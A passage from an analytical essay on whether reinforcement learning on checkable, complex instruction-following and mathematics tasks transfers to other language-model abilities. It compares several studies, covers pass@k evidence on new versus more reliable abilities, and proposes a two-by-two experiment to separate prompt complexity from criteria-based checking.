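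One of the five setups was Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode, apparently the same model that Surge trained. CALIF raised the model's score on AdvancedIF's single requests by 5.1 points, from 41.1% to 46.2%, compared with Surge's gain of 6.0. CALIF's training prompts had only one to five simple constraints each. The comparison is rough, because CALIF used more than 95,000 prompts and Surge about 900. The two teams' scores for the untrained model also differ by seven points, which is more than either gain. Still, Surge's result doesn't show that complex prompts are necessary.

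Training on single requests may also carry over to conversations without complex prompts. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on single requests with simple constraints, and it scored 71.7 on IFBench's conversations, compared with 68.6 for the same model trained on conversations. However, the constraint appears in the last message of these conversations, so unlike MultiChallenge, they don't test whether a model remembers it.

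Developers now often combine several kinds of checks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) credits a 24.7% gain on IFBench to a mixture of constraints checked by programs, constraints checked by judges, and prompts with many judged constraints. Using a mixture makes sense when building a model, but the overall gain can't show which part helped.

### Simple and complex prompts compared

The clearest comparison of simple and complex training tasks comes from image generation. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) describes models trained to draw scenes with the right numbers of objects in the right relations to one another. Training only on simple scenes raised accuracy on the full test from 2.8% to 28.3%. Accuracy also rose on scenes more complex than any in the training data, but the gain shrank from 17.2 points on the least complex of these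 to 1.4 on the most complex. A model trained on scenes from the test's full range of complexity reached 46.6% overall and 21.8% on the most complex scenes.

On scenes beyond its training range, the model trained on easy scenes closed 79% of the gap to the model trained on the full range in meeting individual number requirements, but only 55% in getting every number in a scene right. For relations, the figures were 64% and 46%. Simple tasks apparently made the model reliable at single requirements, while complex tasks taught it to meet them all together. This supports the premise that complex tasks demand something extra, although the full-range model had also practised on the kind of scene used in the test.

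For text, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, compared several ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts from ShareGPT. They added simple format constraints to the prompts, wrote rubrics for the prompts as they stood, or rewrote the prompts as detailed scenarios before writing rubrics. For example, "how much testosterone level are safe in mens" became a case in which a sports medicine consultant has to interpret a powerlifter's blood test. Language models did the rewriting, wrote the rubrics and marked the answers during training. Zhang and colleagues then tested the models on legal, moral and narrative reasoning, which the training hadn't targeted, and on ArenaHard, a set of difficult requests:

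| Training | Average of the three reasoning tests | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 56.4 | 71.0 |
| Simple format constraints | 56.7 | 63.8 |
| Original prompts with rubrics | 58.1 | 68.6 |
| Rewritten prompts with rubrics | 62.7 | 76.5 |

Training on simple constraints barely improved scores on the reasoning tests and lowered the model's ArenaHard score, much as it lowered AlpacaEval scores for Pyatkin and colleagues. Training on the rewritten prompts gave the best results on all three reasoning tests. But rewriting made the prompts both more complex and easier to check, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

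Making a prompt more specific doesn't always make the answers easier to check. When a cruder method rewrote the testosterone question to ask for the limit in a particular medical society's guideline, all four of the model's answers failed all six criteria, so the criteria couldn't distinguish between them. With the blood-test scenario, 10 of 13 criteria distinguished between the answers.

Other details of the method may have contributed. Zhang and colleagues kept only rewritten prompts with a pass rate between 20% and 50%, and removing this filter lowered the ArenaHard score by 6.8 points. They also based the rubric criteria on what stronger models had included in their answers, so training with the rubrics may have transferred some of those models' knowledge. The results on the reasoning tests come from single runs.

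### Transfer from mathematics

Mathematics problems have checkable answers and often take many steps, so training on them is another test of the argument. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 20 reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and found that many had improved at mathematics without improving elsewhere. Gains transferred better in models trained with RL than in models trained with SFT.

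To check this, they trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in both ways. The example answers for SFT were correct solutions by a larger Qwen model, and the reward for RL depended on whether the final answer was right. These are the average scores:

| Tests | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
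| Other tasks (such as conversation and following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

SFT on mathematics seriously hurt performance on other tasks, while RL seemed to improve it. The paper gives the RL model's average on other reasoning tasks as 60.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.

The improvement is narrower than the averages suggest. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by comparing relative gains. If $R_b$ is a model's score on test $b$, and a group of tests $g$ has $n_g$ members, the group's gain and the transferability index are

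$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b \in g}\frac{R_b^{\text{trained}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}}, \qquad T_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta_g}{\Delta_{\text{maths}}}.$$

Dividing by the base score gives great weight to tests on which the base model did badly. RL raised the score on a planning test from 10.7 to 65.4, and that one test accounts for 87% of the relative gain in other reasoning. A conversation test on which the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2 accounts for 88% of the gain on other tasks. The IFEval score rose only from 69.2 to 70.0.

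A base model can score very low because it doesn't answer in the form a test expects, and any RL might correct that. QUBRIC's results fit this explanation. Its Qwen model had already been through SFT, and RL on mathematics only moved its average on the three reasoning tests from 56.4 to 56.1. Without a length penalty, the average fell to 52.0, mainly because the model's reasoning grew so long that the length limit cut off two-thirds of its answers on the narrative test. ByteDance's coding-first schedule doesn't settle the question either, since its clearest gains were in coding, mathematics and science.

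Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. We would have no reason to expect such a gap if practice on checkable tasks helped equally with everything. But the gap could grow even while performance on both kinds of task improves, so it suggests that transfer is incomplete rather than absent.

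### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Even when training raises a model's score on unfamiliar tasks, the model may only be doing more reliably what it could sometimes do before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail a single attempt and seem unable to solve it, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 independent attempts.

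Yue and colleagues found that models trained with RL did better than their starting models with one attempt at each problem, but the starting models overtook them on every benchmark with tens or hundreds of attempts each. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. They read the solutions to 25 problems that a starting model had solved less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them it had reasoned correctly at least once. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes good reasoning more likely but reduces the range of problems a model can solve. Learning from a stronger model's solutions did expand that range.

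NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) concluded instead that RL that continues for long enough can find strategies that the starting model doesn't produce even in many attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives each side some support. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and got them right 23.5% of the time on single attempts. Short training mostly taught the model to format its work, while longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

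*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used an artificial grammar that let researchers see which steps a model had learned. The starting model knew only individual steps. RL strengthened these and then combined them into complete procedures. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, but for a user, the model can now complete procedures that it couldn't before.

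The strategies a model knows before RL still matter. *Select and Improve* describes models that had learned to reason forwards, backwards, or either way before RL on an artificial kind of arithmetic. Those that knew only one way levelled off at about 60% or 50% on longer problems, while a model that had seen both learned which one suited each problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports better results even with 256 attempts, but in that study a teacher gave guidance on the hardest problems before RL. A developer who wants a model to use a strategy it has never shown should therefore probably put examples of it in the SFT data, then choose RL prompts that require the model to combine what it knows.

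Surge's results don't show whether training gave the model new abilities or made its existing ones more reliable. After CoreCraft training, the share of Toolathlon tasks that the model solved at least once in three attempts rose from 29.6% to 35.2%. The starting model might still catch up if given far more attempts, as the starting models did in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Greater reliability is still valuable, since most users ask a question once.

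### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out whether complexity or checking matters, a developer could vary them separately. The ComplexConstraints training prompts would make a good starting point. For each one, an expert could make a simple version by removing all but two of the requirements and their criteria. The developer would then train copies of the same model on either version, with a reward either from the criteria or from a general reward model that never sees them. For the shop's rota, the four groups would look like this:

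| | Marked against criteria | Scored for general quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple prompt** | A rota with one person per shift and no Sunday shift for Ben; half a mark for each requirement | The same request, with one score for the whole answer |
| **Complex prompt** | The full request, with a mark for each of its six requirements | The same full request, with one score for the whole answer |

Using the same prompts in both columns keeps the subject constant. If the developer compared training on checkable rotas with training on uncheckable poems, the model might do better after one than the other because of the subject rather than whether the tasks could be checked.

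Let $S_{cv}$ be the average score on outside tests, where $c$ is 1 for complex prompts and $v$ is 1 for marking against criteria. The benefit of complexity with criteria is $S_{11} - S_{01}$, and without them it is $S_{10} - S_{00}$. The difference between these benefits is

$$I = (S_{11} - S_{01}) - (S_{10} - S_{00}).$$

If the broadening argument is right, $S_{11}$ will be the highest score and $I$ will be positive, because complex prompts should help most when a check rewards the right skills. If $S_{11}$ and $S_{01}$ are about equal and both are well above the other two, checking matters and simple prompts are enough. If $S_{11}$ and $S_{10}$ are the two high scores, complexity matters and the criteria may not be worth the effort.

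Each group needs several runs. If repeated runs of the same training vary with a standard deviation of two points, one run per group gives $I$ a standard error of four points, so a difference of nearly eight could be chance. Five runs per group would reduce that margin to about 3.5 points. That means 20 runs in total, which is feasible for a model with four billion parameters.

Two differences between the simple and complex groups could still distort the comparison. Complex prompts are harder, so the developer should choose pairs whose simple and complex versions give a similar spread of rewards before training. Complex prompts also produce more feedback. With a median of 19 criteria each, 900 of them provide roughly 17,000 marks per round of answers, compared with 1,800 from the simple versions. An extra group trained on about 8,500 simple prompts would show whether the amount of feedback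 explains the result.

People who had no part in writing the training data should write the outside tests. Some tests should be open-ended and scored by human raters, because AlpacaEval revealed a loss that IFBench couldn't detect. Giving each model 256 attempts at a sample of the checkable tests would show whether the training had added abilities or only made existing ones more reliable.
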